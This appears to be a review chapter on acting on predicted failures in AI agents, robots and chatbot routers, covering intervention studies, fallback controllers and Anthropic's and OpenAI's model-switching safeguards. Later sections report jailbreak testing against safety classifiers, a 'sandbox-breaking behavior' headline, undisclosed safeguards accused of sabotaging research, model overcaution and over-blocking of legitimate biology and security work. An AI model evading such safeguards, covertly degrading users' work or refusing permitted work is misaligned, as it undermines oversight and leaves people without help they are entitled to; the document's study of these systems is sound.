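VoS raised the average score in all 12 settings tested. The average gain was 7.8 points, and the smallest was about one point. On ALFWorld, the success rate of Google's Gemma agent rose from 74.5% to 82.6% when VoS intervened during the run. Gemma failed on only 25.5% of the tasks without interventions, so the recovery rate must have been at least 2.9 times the disruption rate for interventions to help. In Writer's pilot on the same benchmark, the disruption rate was almost five times the recovery rate. An agent that usually succeeds can still benefit from interventions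 if they are selective and the help is good.

The training target mattered here too. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, Gemma agents completed 69.0% of tasks without help. When VoS could look back over the completed run, the version trained to predict failure raised this to 69.3%, and the version trained on measured effects raised it to 73.4%. The gap was smaller for interventions during the run (72.5% and 73.6%). The main obstacle is training data, because each new agent, type of task and kind of intervention needs its own large set of alternative endings.

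Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller controlled comparison in *Sentry*. Their system, Sentry, watches an agent for problems such as loops and unsupported claims, and gives it advice that worked on similar problems before. At 200 points where Sentry was about to intervene, the researchers copied the agent's state and continued once with the advice and once without. The run with advice got a higher final score in 74 cases, the same score in 101 and a lower one in 25. The agent got over the immediate problem 60.5% of the time with advice and 33.5% without it, so a simple before-and-after count would have wrongly attributed the whole 60.5% to Sentry.

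Sentry's results also support Writer's warning. On a simulated shopping site, the agent earned an average reward of 0.170 on its own and 0.468 with Sentry. Intervening without first checking whether the agent needed help lowered the reward to 0.136.

The wording of the help can matter as much as its timing. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a critic blocked actions that appeared to contain something the agent had made up. With specific feedback about what was wrong, 2.9% of blocks were false, compared with 9.4% with a general warning. But added detail helped one model and hurt another when Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning on HotPotQA with an explanation of the problem. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

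### Stopping early and waiting

Stopping a run can't disrupt the agent's reasoning, but it can end a run that would have succeeded. To find out when stopping saves enough computation to be worthwhile, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks the agent solved. On one set of 250 programming tasks, stopping runs that looked likely to fail led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than using the budget on the tasks with the best chance of success per token. Adding the stopping rule to that strategy didn't help either.

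Early in a run, the tested monitors had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts at the same task. Stopping a run helped only if the AUROC reached about 0.84 with a large budget, or 0.93 with a smaller one. On another set of tasks, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget was large. These experiments counted only computation and solved tasks, so stopping might still be the right response to a dangerous action.

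The operator can also wait, because agents often correct their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The share ranged from 46% to 66% among three agents on desktop tasks and was 33% for a fourth agent on web tasks. Intervening at every error would therefore often interrupt an agent that would have recovered without help.

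The comparison of expected costs should include waiting for the agent to correct itself. The expected cost of waiting is the chance that the agent won't recover, multiplied by the extra damage done in the meantime. A wrong click on a menu usually does little harm if it goes uncorrected for three more steps. But if the agent's next action would send a payment or delete a file, waiting may not be justified even if the agent has a good chance of correcting itself.

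## Keeping a safe fallback available in robots and vehicles

The expected-cost rule applies only to responses that are still possible, and a moving machine can lose its options quickly. A drone that could have landed in a field two seconds ago may now be over a busy road. Even a perfect prediction comes too late if no safe response remains. Designers therefore have to prepare a fallback before anything goes wrong, and they sometimes have to restrict normal operation to keep it available.

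### How much warning is enough?

An alarm comes in time only if

warning time > decision time + fallback time

The warning time runs from the alarm to the moment the failure would happen if nothing changed. The decision time is how long it takes to choose a response. The fallback time is how long before the failure the response must start for it to work.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its monitor warns of an obstacle 60 m ahead, which it would hit in 3 seconds at that speed. If the brakes slow the car by 5 m/s every second, it needs v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The car covers 40 m in 2 seconds at 20 m/s, so it must start braking at least 2 seconds before the expected impact, which leaves 1 second to decide.

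The table below takes decision times measured on robots and applies them to this car. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports times for a simple safety check and for a full decision with a learned model, both run on a robot's onboard computer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports reply times for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo over the internet.

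| What makes the decision | Decision time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple safety check | 0.014 s | 0.3 m | Stops 19.7 m short of the obstacle |
| Learned model on the robot | 0.59 s | 11.8 m | Stops 8.2 m short |
| Language model over the internet | 3.1 s | 62 m | Hits the obstacle before braking |

Driving more slowly leaves more time to decide. At 13 m/s (47 km/h), the car would cover about 40 m while it waited for the language model and another 17 m while braking, so it would stop about 3 m short.

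Tests of failure prediction often don't measure whether an alarm leaves enough time to respond. For instance, VLA-TuG's early-detection score counts an alarm at the onset of failure as early, although such an alarm may leave no time to respond.

### Switching to a simpler controller

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a general way to meet the timing condition, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time. It performs well, but nobody can verify that it is always safe. A backup controller is simple enough to verify, and engineers work out beforehand the states from which it can bring the machine to safety, called its recovery region. A switch monitors the machine and hands control to the backup before the machine leaves that region.

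In the car example, the backup could brake as hard as possible. Its recovery region would then be every combination of speed and distance at which the car can still stop in time. At 20 m/s, the boundary is 40 m from the obstacle. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 m between checks, so the switch has to act while at least 42 m remain.

In Simplex, the switch depends only on the car's speed and distance, so the guarantee holds however badly the complex controller performs, without any need to predict its mistakes. SOTER, a 2019 programming framework for robots, builds on the same idea and also sets conditions for returning control to the complex controller once the robot is well inside the safe region.

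But the switch needs accurate information about the machine's state. If the car's camera system estimates that an obstacle is 80 m away when it is 30 m away, the switch will leave the complex controller in charge until it is too late to stop.

### When the robot can no longer see

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) address the case where a learned vision system fails and the robot no longer knows where it is. They point out that a fallback can be dangerous itself, because a drone that lands as soon as its vision fails may come down in a tree or on a road.

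Their method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again. Fallback-safe MPC makes two plans at every step. The normal plan heads for the goal, and the fallback plan ends in a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe without its vision system. More exactly, R is a recovery set if there is a policy π such that

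f(x, π(y), w) ∈ R for every state x in R and every disturbance w

Here f gives the robot's next state, y is the reading from the sensors that still work, and w is a disturbance within known limits, such as wind. The states in which a drone has landed in a field form a recovery set, because the drone can switch off its motors and stay there without vision.

The two plans must start with the same action. Suppose the robot carries out that action at step 10 and the alarm comes at step 11. The rest of the fallback plan made at step 10 still leads to the recovery set, so the robot can follow it without making a new plan from bad images.

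In one simulation, a drone had to fly over a strip of ground where landing was unsafe, such as a busy road. To keep a fallback available, it slowed down before anything had gone wrong and stayed within reach of a landing area on the near side. It crossed once it had found a plan that reached a landing area on the far side. With a different controller, which looked for a landing plan only after the drone's vision had failed, the drone had to crash-land in the strip.

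The guarantee that the robot stays safe depends on several assumptions:

- The remaining sensors are always accurate.
- The model of the robot's motion is correct, and disturbances stay within their limits.
- A valid fallback plan exists at the start.
- The alarm comes no later than the first step at which the vision system's error exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

A higher error limit triggers the fallback less often but forces the robot to leave wider margins in normal operation.

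The assumption about the alarm is the hardest to meet, and Sinha and colleagues use conformal calibration for it. Unlike the max-conformal method for robot monitors, which uses successful runs to limit false alarms, theirs uses runs in which the vision system failed, to limit missed alarms. The chance that the robot stays safe for a whole run is at least

1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − D

where δ is the chosen risk level, m is the number of calibration runs with a vision failure, and D measures how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration. If D is zero, a total risk of 5% requires at least 20 recorded failures, and a total risk of 1% requires at least 100. With fewer, the method can keep its promise only by always raising an alarm. In a new environment D is unknown and could be large enough to make the guarantee worthless.

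The researchers tested the full method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway, with braking to a stop as the fallback. The aircraft's vision system had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In an earlier demonstration without the fallback, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs after rain began. After 100 calibration runs, the researchers tested the method on 900 new runs with changing weather. With the total risk set to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure.

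This is a good result with little calibration data, but the test weather came from the same distribution as the calibration weather. The method also doesn't allow a return to normal operation, so a brief shower would end the trip.

### Buying time for a slower decision

A robot with fallbacks available still needs a way to decide whether to use one and which one to use. An unfamiliar object in the camera image may be harmless, and there may be several places to land. A language model might be able to make these decisions, but the robot has to stay safe until the model responds.

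AESOP, the system in the 2024 paper by Sinha and colleagues, combines a fast anomaly detector with a slow language model. The detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding and compares it with embeddings of earlier, uneventful scenes. If none of them is similar enough, it flags an anomaly. On the drone's onboard computer, finding the objects in an image and computing the embedding together take about 0.05 seconds.

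Meanwhile, the controller keeps a recovery plan for each of several safe places. The plans must all start the same way, and this shared part must last as long as the language model might need to answer. In the simulations, each plan covered 4 seconds, of which the first 1.5 seconds were shared. When the detector flags an anomaly, the drone starts on the shared part, which usually means slowing down. The language model then either dismisses the anomaly, so that the drone carries on towards its goal, or picks one of the plans, which are all still possible because the drone has flown only the part they share.

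The researchers compared three controllers in 500 simulated flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment. The table shows how often the drone safely reached the place the language model chose.

| Controller | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery plan only after the language model answers | 15% |
| Fallback-safe MPC | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The design guarantees the 100% result as long as the language model answers in time and the drone moves as predicted. Fallback-safe MPC did badly because it kept flying normally while it waited for the answer. Its guarantee assumes an immediate alarm, so the test shows the effect of leaving out the decision time and doesn't show that the fallback plans were bad.

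AESOP also worked on a real drone in a few test scenarios. The drone was supposed to land on a red box. When another drone was in the way, it landed on a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. When there was an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, the drone slowed down until the language model had classified the keyboard as harmless. The researchers allowed 4.3 seconds for an answer because 95% of 500 trial queries had taken no longer than that. About one reply in 20 could therefore come too late, though none did in the flights. The researchers don't specify what the drone should do in that case, but a default recovery plan seems an obvious precaution.

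The guarantee doesn't cover the language model's judgement. In a text-based test with anomalies that an air taxi might meet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used on the drone, called for a fallback in 82% of the dangerous cases and 28% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 did better, with 89% and 10%, but it took 18.9 seconds on average to answer when queried from the drone's computer. The drone's plans covered only 10 seconds, so they would usually have run out before GPT-4 answered. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but a designer still has to measure their speed and accuracy on the task.

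The anomaly detector can also miss an anomaly, in which case the language model never receives it. On simulated driving scenes, the best text-based version of the detector was about 94% accurate when given correct descriptions of the objects, but at most 70% accurate when the descriptions came from an automatic object detector. The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the simulated images and the real ones used to train the object detector.

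### Stopping or slowing down

Zhong and colleagues, who work at a Chinese robotics company, arrange their fallbacks as a ladder. At each step, the robot considers up to 16 possible movements, and a learned model ranks them by expected progress and risk. A separate program called a shield then removes any movement that breaks a fixed rule, such as a joint limit. One of the rules is that the robot must still be able to brake safely after the movement. If no movement passes, the robot turns to the ladder:

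1. Stop with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Back up to the last position from which an acceptable movement existed.
3. Generate more possible movements and check them again.
4. Call a person to take over by remote control.

In the paper, the robot tries these steps in order until one succeeds. Taken literally, this means it would never get past the first step, a safe stop, which the paper assumes is always available. Presumably the robot stops first and then uses the other steps to start moving again.

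The shield takes 14 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s covers about 3 cm. A full decision with the learned model typically takes 590 milliseconds, during which the robot covers about 1.2 m. The robot therefore runs the shield itself at every step and uses the learned model's ranking whenever it is ready. If the ranking comes late, the robot may choose a worse movement, but the shield still applies the same rules.

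A response can also be gradual, rather than a ladder of distinct steps. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray as fast as it can. A sudden change of direction can make the object slide off, and after a certain moment even an emergency stop can't prevent this.

To find the last moment at which an emergency stop would still save the object, the researchers replayed each failed run with the stop at different times. If the object fell at 0.8 seconds, they would first try a stop at 0.4. If that worked, they would try 0.6, and if that was too late, 0.5, and so on. The researchers used these deadlines to train PREFAIL to produce a risk score that reaches 0.5 at the deadline and 1 when the object falls. Its inputs include camera images, the robot's movements and the object's motion relative to the tray.

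The deadline already allows for the time the stop takes, so an alarm is in time if it comes before the deadline. The table compares one version of PREFAIL with Fail-Detect, an anomaly detector tested in ten versions. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct and in time. The last column shows how much of the time up to the deadline had passed when a correct alarm came.

| Tests | Method | Precision | Recall | Time used before the alarm |
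|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PREFAIL | 99.1% | 99.5% | 93% |
| Simulation | Fail-Detect | 37–39% | 100% | 8–27% |
| Real robot | PREFAIL | 94.4% | 98.5% | 93% |
| Real robot | Fail-Detect | 48–51% | 100% | 20–30% |

Fail-Detect flagged every run, so it caught every failure. But PREFAIL had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on failed runs with known deadlines, while Fail-Detect is designed to work without failure data.

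PREFAIL's recall can overstate how often it warns in time, because the paper counts a late alarm as a false positive, which lowers precision, and not as a missed failure, which would lower recall. Even if all the false positives on the real robot were late alarms, PREFAIL would still have given timely warning of about 93% of failures, a strong result for a task this fast.

Shangguan and colleagues treat an alarm that comes late, but still before the deadline, as better than an early one because the robot gets more of its work done first. But this leaves very little margin. If the deadline is half a second into a run, an alarm after 93% of that time leaves 35 milliseconds, about one frame of the robot's 30-frames-per-second cameras. Any extra delay in the software or network could make the alarm useless.

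Slowing the robot gradually as risk rises relies less on a last-moment alarm. The robot runs at full speed when the risk score is 0 and slows in proportion as the score rises, reaching its minimum speed at 0.5. In the paper's example, a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds would have failed at about 0.86 seconds. With speed control, the robot finished it successfully in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

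This is only one run, and the paper gives no overall success rate for speed control. PREFAIL also learned from runs at maximum speed, so its scores may be less accurate once the robot slows.

A false alarm does less harm with a gradual response, because it delays the robot by a fraction of a second instead of stopping the production line. But slowing down only helps if a slower movement is safer, and it may not be enough if the risk jumps suddenly. A robot could use both methods, slowing down as the risk rises and switching to the ladder if no acceptable movement remains.

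### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these designs treat a stopped machine as safe, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The taxiing simulation only required the aircraft to stay on the runway, so a stop would have counted as safe even with another aircraft about to land.

One reply is to define the safe states more carefully. In self-driving cars, a minimal-risk manoeuvre is a procedure that brings the car to the least dangerous state available. This might mean stopping on the hard shoulder or, if there isn't one, slowing down in lane with the hazard lights on. Fallback-safe MPC can represent this in principle. The drone's recovery set included landing beside the road but not on it, and a car's could include the hard shoulder but not the middle lane. The controller would then have to keep the shoulder within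 reach, perhaps by avoiding the outer lanes or leaving larger gaps.

Stopping a car safely after its cameras fail is much harder than landing a drone in an empty field. A car that brakes gently from 30 m/s (108 km/h), losing 3 m/s every second, needs 10 seconds and 150 m to stop. If its cameras fail at the start, it has to follow a plan made before the failure while other drivers change lanes around it. Safety would be guaranteed only if the plan allowed for everything those drivers might do in that time, and there may be no such plan. An independent sensor, such as radar, would help more than a better alarm, because the car could then adjust its plan on the way to the shoulder.

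Sometimes no available state is safe, for example in a tunnel without a shoulder. The operator then has to compare the expected harm from each remaining option, and driving on slowly with poor vision may be better than stopping.

### Safe but useless

One weakness of fallback-safe MPC is that its safety guarantee holds even if the monitor always raises an alarm, just as a robot avoids every collision if it never moves. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that developers should report how often a robot uses its fallbacks as well as how often it collides. They tested several versions of their system on simulated household tasks, with 600 runs each.

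| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With a basic collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| With the full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| With learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| With learned ranking and the full shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice of movement, with the shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

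Choosing movements at random behind a shield leads to fewer collisions than using the learned ranking without one. It is still a poor way to control the robot, because it completes fewer than a third of its tasks and gets stuck more than any other version.

The full shield cut collisions from 18% to 4%, but the robot got stuck more often. Adding the learned ranking raised the success rate from 55% to 62% and reduced the use of fallbacks from 11% to 8%. Prediction helped by steering the robot away from situations that would have required a fallback. The combined system's success rate was also 3 points higher than that of ranking alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The combined system still had a 3% collision rate, which shows that the shield can only rule out hazards that are in its model of the robot and its surroundings.

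The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses each step of the ladder, but it gives only the total, which doesn't show how disruptive the fallbacks were. If the 8% were all brief stops, the robot might lose a few seconds in 80 of every 1,000 runs. If they were all calls for help, a person would have to take over in all 80. The paper also reports that people intervened in 12% of runs. That is more than the fallback rate, so at least a third of the runs with an intervention involved no fallback.

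## Sending risky requests to a different language model

When a language model seems likely to fail on a request, a chatbot company can send the request to another model, since it usually has several available. It chooses between them using two different predictions. The request should go to a stronger model if the first one will probably answer badly, but it may be safer to send it to a weaker model if a good answer could help someone do serious harm.

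For example, a company's best model might give a competent answer to someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus, which is the failure the company wants to prevent. On a hard geometry problem, by contrast, a cheap model may give a wrong answer, but a correct answer can't hurt anyone.

### Routing by difficulty

A router is a program that picks a model for each request. In the simplest design, a cheap model answers unless the predicted quality of its answer falls below a threshold, in which case the request goes to an expensive model. The prediction can come from an assessor trained on the cheap model's past results.

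However, a router should predict how much switching models would help, not just whether the first model will fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, without web access, the fast model, gpt-5-main, correctly answered 46% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answered 55%. If the reasoning model gets every question right that the fast model does, a router that perfectly predicted the fast model's failures would send 54% of the questions to the reasoning model, which would fail on most of them too. Switching would help on only 9% of all questions, so a router that predicted this benefit could reach the same accuracy with a sixth of the switches.

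In the handover experiment by Zhang and colleagues, predicting the benefit of a handover rather than failure cut handovers from 48% to 35% of tasks and raised the success rate from 37% to 45%. At invented prices of $1 per attempted task and another $10 per handover, the average cost per successful task would fall from about $15.70 to $10.

The possible saving also depends on the price gap between the models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives average costs per test task of $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $2.03 for its Claude Opus 5. At those averages, sending half of the tasks to Opus 5 instead of Fable 5 would save only about 13%, before subtracting the cost of running the router and fixing its mistakes.

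### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to OpenAI, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, ChatGPT switched to smaller versions of the two models. OpenAI planned to combine the models into one later.

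OpenAI kept training the router on three signals from real use: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. But users who don't notice a mistake have no reason to switch models, and they may prefer an answer because it flatters them. Correctness is easy to measure for a sum but not for advice about a job offer. If only one model answers, nobody learns how the other would have done. The same problem arises when an alarm stops a robot, because nobody learns whether the robot would have succeeded.

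The choice of model can affect safety as well as quality. When OpenAI tested prompts meant to get round refusals on non-violent crime, the reasoning model gave acceptable answers 99.5% of the time and the fast model 93.4%. A router trained only to save money without losing quality would not account for that difference.

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users complained about lost control, worse performance and the removal of favourite older models. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he thought the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which then gave contradictory answers, though he could not confirm this. He still expected routing to last, partly because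 it lets companies keep using older models for questions whose answers don't change.

### Choosing a weaker model on purpose

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for dangerous requests. These are separate, smaller AI systems that can stop Fable from answering. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). At launch, flagged requests in all three areas went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

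Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes switching in the company's own apps. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless. Claude then reruns the request on an Opus model, tells the user it switched and labels the answer with the model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

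Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get a refusal by default when a classifier flags a request. To have Opus answer instead, they have to request the fallback in every call (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A classifier can also interrupt an answer that Fable has already started, and with Anthropic's built-in fallback, Opus then continues from the partial answer. If an application runs several agents, only the agent with the flagged request moves to Opus.

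Sending flagged requests to a weaker model does less harm to legitimate users than refusing them. Suppose 10 of a million biology requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 will be correct, and refusing every flagged request would leave about 10,000 harmless ones unanswered. With a fallback model, most of those get a useful answer, though perhaps a less expert one. Because a false alarm then does less harm, the expected-cost rule justifies flagging requests at a lower level of risk. This argument depends on the fallback model, Opus, being unable to give the dangerous help itself.

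Better classifiers can reduce the false alarms, but the text of a request may not reveal what the person wants to do with the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner and a drug developer could ask the same question about that venom.

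One response to a risky request is to find out more about the person making it. Anthropic has verification programmes through which security and life-science organisations can apply for access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes another approach, safe completions, which trains a model to be as helpful as safety policy allows instead of complying fully or refusing. Such a model might explain how a disease spreads but leave out laboratory instructions. This approach relies less on guessing the user's intent, but the capable model itself has to keep dangerous details out of its answer.

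### Different responses to different risks

The table compares the launch arrangements with those described on Anthropic's support pages in September 2026. "Dual-use" requests could serve good or harmful purposes.

| Risk flagged | Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Fable 5 and 5.1, September 2026 | Opus 5, September 2026 | Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
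| Biology | Opus 4.8 answers most requests | Opus 5 answers many dual-use requests | No fallback | Opus 5 answers dual-use requests |
| Developing frontier language models | Not announced | An Opus model answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers | An Opus model answers | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the models have different biology safeguards because their capabilities differ. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk, so it has no biology fallback and uses safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's.

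The same reasoning applies to cybersecurity. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5's classifiers allow it to look for weaknesses in source code but not to write programs that exploit them.

Opus 5 and 5.5 block distillation requests outright. The support page gives no reason for treating this risk differently, but a weaker model's answers might still be useful for training a competitor. The classifiers look for attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and users can still ask Claude to explain an answer.

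Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 4.8 still answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 still answers flagged biology requests. The page also lists Opus 5.5 among the models available through the cyber verification programme, although the earlier support page had excluded that model.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, although it knew many would be harmless. It says the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. People with no interest in biology got the new model sooner, but biologists had to use an older one.

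In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote the rules for what to flag, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The update reached Claude's own apps and developer platform on 6 August, but customers using Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services had to wait longer.

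Users could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An 85% fall in flagged requests doesn't show how well the classifier still catches dangerous ones. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, of which 20 were dangerous, and the new one flags 150. The fall is 85% whether those 150 include all 20 dangerous requests or only 10. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring but doesn't measure what share of dangerous requests it catches.

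When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) again reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This figure probably refers to the August improvement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks overall with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the August and November figures applied to the same requests and nothing else changed, biology blocks would be at about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic says the safeguards remain as robust as before.

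### Conversations that show distress

OpenAI has also used its router for conversations in which the user may be at risk. The aim is to choose a model that handles the conversation better, which doesn't have to be a less capable one.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The router made a new decision for each message, so a switch was temporary. Claude's fallback, by contrast, lasts until the user switches back.

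OpenAI changed which model receives these requests soon afterwards. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), which gives the company's position as of October, says that OpenAI had been sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. If the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model, OpenAI would now send those parts to GPT-5 Instant to give a helpful answer more quickly. OpenAI says mental health experts guided the changes, which also help ChatGPT calm conversations and direct people to crisis services.

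A reasoning model may give a better answer, but a long pause could harm someone in distress. The GPT-5 system card has indirect evidence about how much using the fast model instead might lower quality. On OpenAI's test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast model gpt-5-main 0.052 and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. Most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o, and using the reasoning model instead of the fast one added little. But sycophancy is only part of handling a crisis well, and OpenAI's October document doesn't give the router's detection or false-alarm rate for distress.

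The same document describes a plan to predict whether a user is under 18. When the system isn't confident, it will give the user the version of ChatGPT with more protections, and adults will be able to correct a mistake by verifying their age. OpenAI is treating failing to identify a teenager as a worse error than inconveniencing an adult.

### Harmless requests that trigger an alarm

The most common complaint about Fable's classifiers is that they stop legitimate work. Anthropic accepted this from the start, saying it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious. It replied that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

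The 5% figure is a poor measure of how the classifiers affect particular users. If 4% of users were biologists and all their sessions triggered a fallback, the average would be only 4%, even though Fable would be useless for their work. The figure also isn't a false-alarm rate, because it doesn't separate harmless sessions from dangerous ones.

Defensive security work is also hard to distinguish from attack. In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff describes an outside evaluation in which a request for a plan to secure an application went to Opus 4.8. He also points out that users can't work out from Anthropic's 55% figure how likely their own requests are to be blocked. A single case can't establish a rate either, but it shows that the new version could still flag a defensive request.

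Users now pay for some false alarms. In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before Fable had written anything. By September, it did charge if the block concerned biology, distillation or the development of frontier language models. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories have its lowest false-positive rates. The support pages don't state those rates, so a biologist who pays for a wrongly blocked request can't tell how unusual that is.

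### Switches that users could not see

If a system switches models without telling the user, the user can mistake the result of a false alarm for an ordinary bad answer. They may conclude that the task is too hard for the best model, or rely on the answer more than they should. A label disclosing the switch lets them check the work, try another tool or complain.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback in the three areas it listed. But Fable 5 also had research safeguards that Anthropic had not disclosed. On 11 June, within days of the launch, Dent reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026) that the company had reversed this policy. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Stakeholders, One Safeguard Update*, the change made fallbacks visible and added refusal codes that developers' software can read. The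 later support pages list work on frontier language models among the areas where a visible fallback may occur.

The dispute returned in November 2026. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, reported that Anthropic blamed some recent complaints on the model being overcautious, and said it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June. Overcaution would also explain why visible fallbacks have not ended the suspicion, because the label shows only when a classifier has moved a request to another model, not when the selected model has held back on its own.

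Products built on Anthropic's API may not show users a switch from Fable to Opus, even when Anthropic's own apps would. According to Bricken and colleagues, if a classifier acts before Fable has produced any output, the user of a streaming application sees Opus's answer begin with no message about the switch. Later answers in that conversation may also lack this message. The usage record shows which model answered, but the developer has to check it and tell the user.

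ChatGPT's safety router would also have been more transparent with a label on each answer naming the model that wrote it. After strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", which helps only people who already suspect that the model has changed.

### Measuring the classifiers from outside

Fallbacks also make a model harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when evaluators used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had done each task. Evaluators who used the API without a fallback got refusals instead.

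Suppose Fable solves 80% of the tasks on some test and Opus solves 50%, and a tenth of the tasks trigger a fallback to Opus. If those tasks are typical, the reported score will be 77% with fallbacks and 72% if refusals count as failures. A customer of the app would get the 77% success rate, while Fable alone can reach 80%. Both rates are useful, but a comparison between models is misleading if it mixes the two rates.

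Outside groups have tested whether people can evade the safeguards. If those tests count as independent evaluations of the classifier itself, Tech Jacks Solutions overstated its complaint in June that there had been none. Anthropic reported that an outside partner found no case in which Fable 5 complied with a harmful single-message request about cyberattacks, even with 30 publicly known evasion techniques. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short test.

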